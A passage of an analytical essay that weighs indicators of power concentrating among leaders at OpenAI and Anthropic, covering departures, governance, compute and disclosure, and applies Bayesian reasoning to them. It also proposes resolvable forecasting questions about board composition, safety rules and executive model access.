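| Safety departures | OpenAI dismissed three researchers and put safety under a research executive | Fewer people can object, and others may be afraid to | It was tracing a leak, and it wanted closer coordination |
| | Coxon and Sharma resigned from Anthropic | Critics were leaving | Neither publicly complained about who decides, and other critics stayed |
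| Governance changes | OpenAI's president kept the duties of an executive who left | One fewer senior person has to agree | She left because of illness, and the Foundation can still halt a release |
| | Anthropic's founders gained 50.1% of the general vote | Four people can decide most shareholder votes | The trust can still elect most of the board |
| Headcount | OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 staff while agents worked more hours than researchers | Growth could hide a shrinking core team | Agents needed help with more than half of their successful longer tasks |
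| | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research in August | Leaders depend less on researchers | METR found that people remained in control |
| Computing power | An executive who helped to divide OpenAI's chips left | Fewer people may now divide them | No change in the process is known |
| | The share of Anthropic's computing costs that went to research rose | Leaders can move chips within one pool unseen | A larger training run would have the same effect |
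| Disclosure | OpenAI told Australia about a breach after 84 days | Leaders decided when outsiders learned | It found the breach late, and later admitted four assessors |
| | Anthropic's founder votes became public months after its first draft filing | The founders settled the change in private | Confidential drafts are normal before a listing |

A critic and a defender could count anywhere from twelve signs to none in this table. Most of the signs also share a cause with others. At OpenAI, the July attack on Hugging Face led to METR's investigation, a planned rewrite of the safety rules and California's lawsuit. It was also why one of the dismissed researchers was in contact with METR, though the leak inquiry began with a different story. Most of the other signs come from July's departures, which changed who supervises safety, products and perhaps computing.

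With a ratio of 2 for each sign, a forecaster who treated OpenAI's six rows as independent would raise her probability from 10% to 88%. If she grouped them under the attack and the July departures, she would have two signs and reach 4/13, or about 31%. The ratio is invented, so neither figure is an estimate of what is happening at OpenAI. The difference comes entirely from the grouping, which she would need to settle before arguing about whether a sign's ratio is 2 or 3.

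At Anthropic, most of the new information about control came from the listing. The seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the voting power, and their ordinary shares add to that. According to Financial Express, each founder's own shares carry about 1.6% of the total voting power after the offering, so the seven have about 61% if they all vote the same way.

How unusual Anthropic's share structure is depends on the comparison. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, places it among other companies whose founders or families keep control. UA.News reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes the arrangement as having no direct precedent among public companies. Both descriptions are reasonable, since unequal votes are common but seven people sharing one special share alongside a trust that elects the board may be unique.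 A base rate for companies with unequal votes is therefore a poor guide to this narrower arrangement, which may have no other cases to count.

The founders also run much of the company. Financial Express lists Tom Brown as chief compute officer, Jared Kaplan as chief science officer, Sam McCandlish as chief architect and Christopher Olah as head of interpretability research (the study of how models work inside). If Brown left, outsiders might record a departure, a smaller voting group and a new head of computing, but these would all be the same event. His job also covers a lot of money. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure.

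### Gaming the signs, or leaving none

A company that knew which signs outsiders were watching could make most of them look normal. It could release a small model on schedule and call it the new flagship, so that the release gap seemed to stay short. It could fill every vacant safety post within a month with people who had never disagreed with the chief executive. It could take away researchers' access to the best model but let them keep their titles and salaries. It could also publish a longer report every year without ever disclosing who approves exceptions.

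Outsiders can also produce false signs. If a rival hires five of a company's safety researchers in one month, the company will have a cluster of departures even though nothing inside it has changed.

Checking indicators against each other makes them harder to game. Researchers without access to the main model will probably stop appearing on papers about it, and a cloud provider's bills should roughly match the computing that a company reports. A mismatch would be more informative than either figure alone, because growth or a stock market listing wouldn't normally cause one. Forecasters could also vary which facts they check and when, but they can't keep the whole list secret, because a company can't answer criticism based on standards it hasn't seen.

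If leaders planned to concentrate control in secret, outsiders might find no evidence to check. Suppose three executives get an unlogged copy of the strongest model while everyone else keeps the access they already had. No one loses access, so no one resigns. The board and the safety rules stay the same, headcount keeps rising, and three people's use is too small to notice in the company's total computing. This is the kind of access gap that Davidson and his co-authors fear, and none of the six indicators would show it unless someone talked.

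The possibility of secret cases limits how reassuring a clean record can be. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that control is concentrating at a company, then sees none of six independent signs. If every company where control is concentrating shows each sign 60% of the time, her estimate should fall to about 0.4%. But if half of those companies hide the change so well that the signs appear no more often than at any other company, her estimate should fall only to about 5%. Checking for sixty more signs of the same kind and finding none would hardly lower it, because almost all of the remaining 5% comes from the possibility that the company is hiding the change. Only a different kind of evidence, such as an assessor reading the access logs, would lower it much further.

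### Questions worth forecasting

A public forecasting question needs an answer that people who disagree about a company will accept. In November 2023, users of the prediction market Manifold bet on why OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman. That question was hard to settle because the board gave no examples of what he had done. The questions drafted here concern documents or published reports instead of motives.

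- During 2027, will directors elected by Anthropic's trust make up half or less of the sitting board for at least 30 consecutive days? The company's Form 8-K filings and proxy statement would settle this by the end of January 2028. An empty seat counts as empty, whatever the reason.
- On 31 December 2027, will five or fewer people decide how Anthropic's founders' share votes? Securities filings would settle it, and the question is void if the share no longer exists.
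- On 30 June 2027, will fewer than two directors of the OpenAI Foundation serve on its board alone? The two published lists of directors would settle it. If Delaware waived its requirement, the answer would still depend on the lists.
- By 31 December 2027, will OpenAI or Anthropic publish safety rules that remove a body whose recommendation, review or approval the rules in force on 1 January 2027 required? Merging two such bodies counts as removing one, but renaming one does not.
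- By 30 September 2027, what will Apollo's public report state about the logging of executives' use of OpenAI's strongest internal model? The possible answers are that executives follow the same rules as other staff, that they follow looser ones, that OpenAI declined to confirm, or that no published report addresses it.

Before a question closes, a forecaster should write down how likely each answer would be if control were concentrating and if it were not. For the question about the trust's majority, she might guess that a "yes" has a 20% chance if control is concentrating and a 5% chance if it is not. That gives a likelihood ratio of 4, so a "yes" would raise her estimate that control is concentrating from 10% to 31%, and a "no" would lower it to about 9%. A question built on news stories, such as whether any of five safety teams will lose three or more people in one quarter of 2027, would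 be almost useless, because ordinary turnover would probably produce a "yes" anyway.

The Apollo question is probably the best of the five, because it concerns access and an outsider would have checked. But it depends on Apollo asking, which the agreed scope of its work doesn't guarantee. The question about safety rules is the easiest for a company to game, since the rules can still name a body after its members stop meeting.

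If real money were at stake, employees could profit from what they know, and their employers would surely forbid it. Some might trade anyway, and a sudden price change would then be a leak. Outsiders would find it hard to interpret, because they couldn't tell whether the trades came from an engineer who had seen the access list or a stranger acting on a guess.
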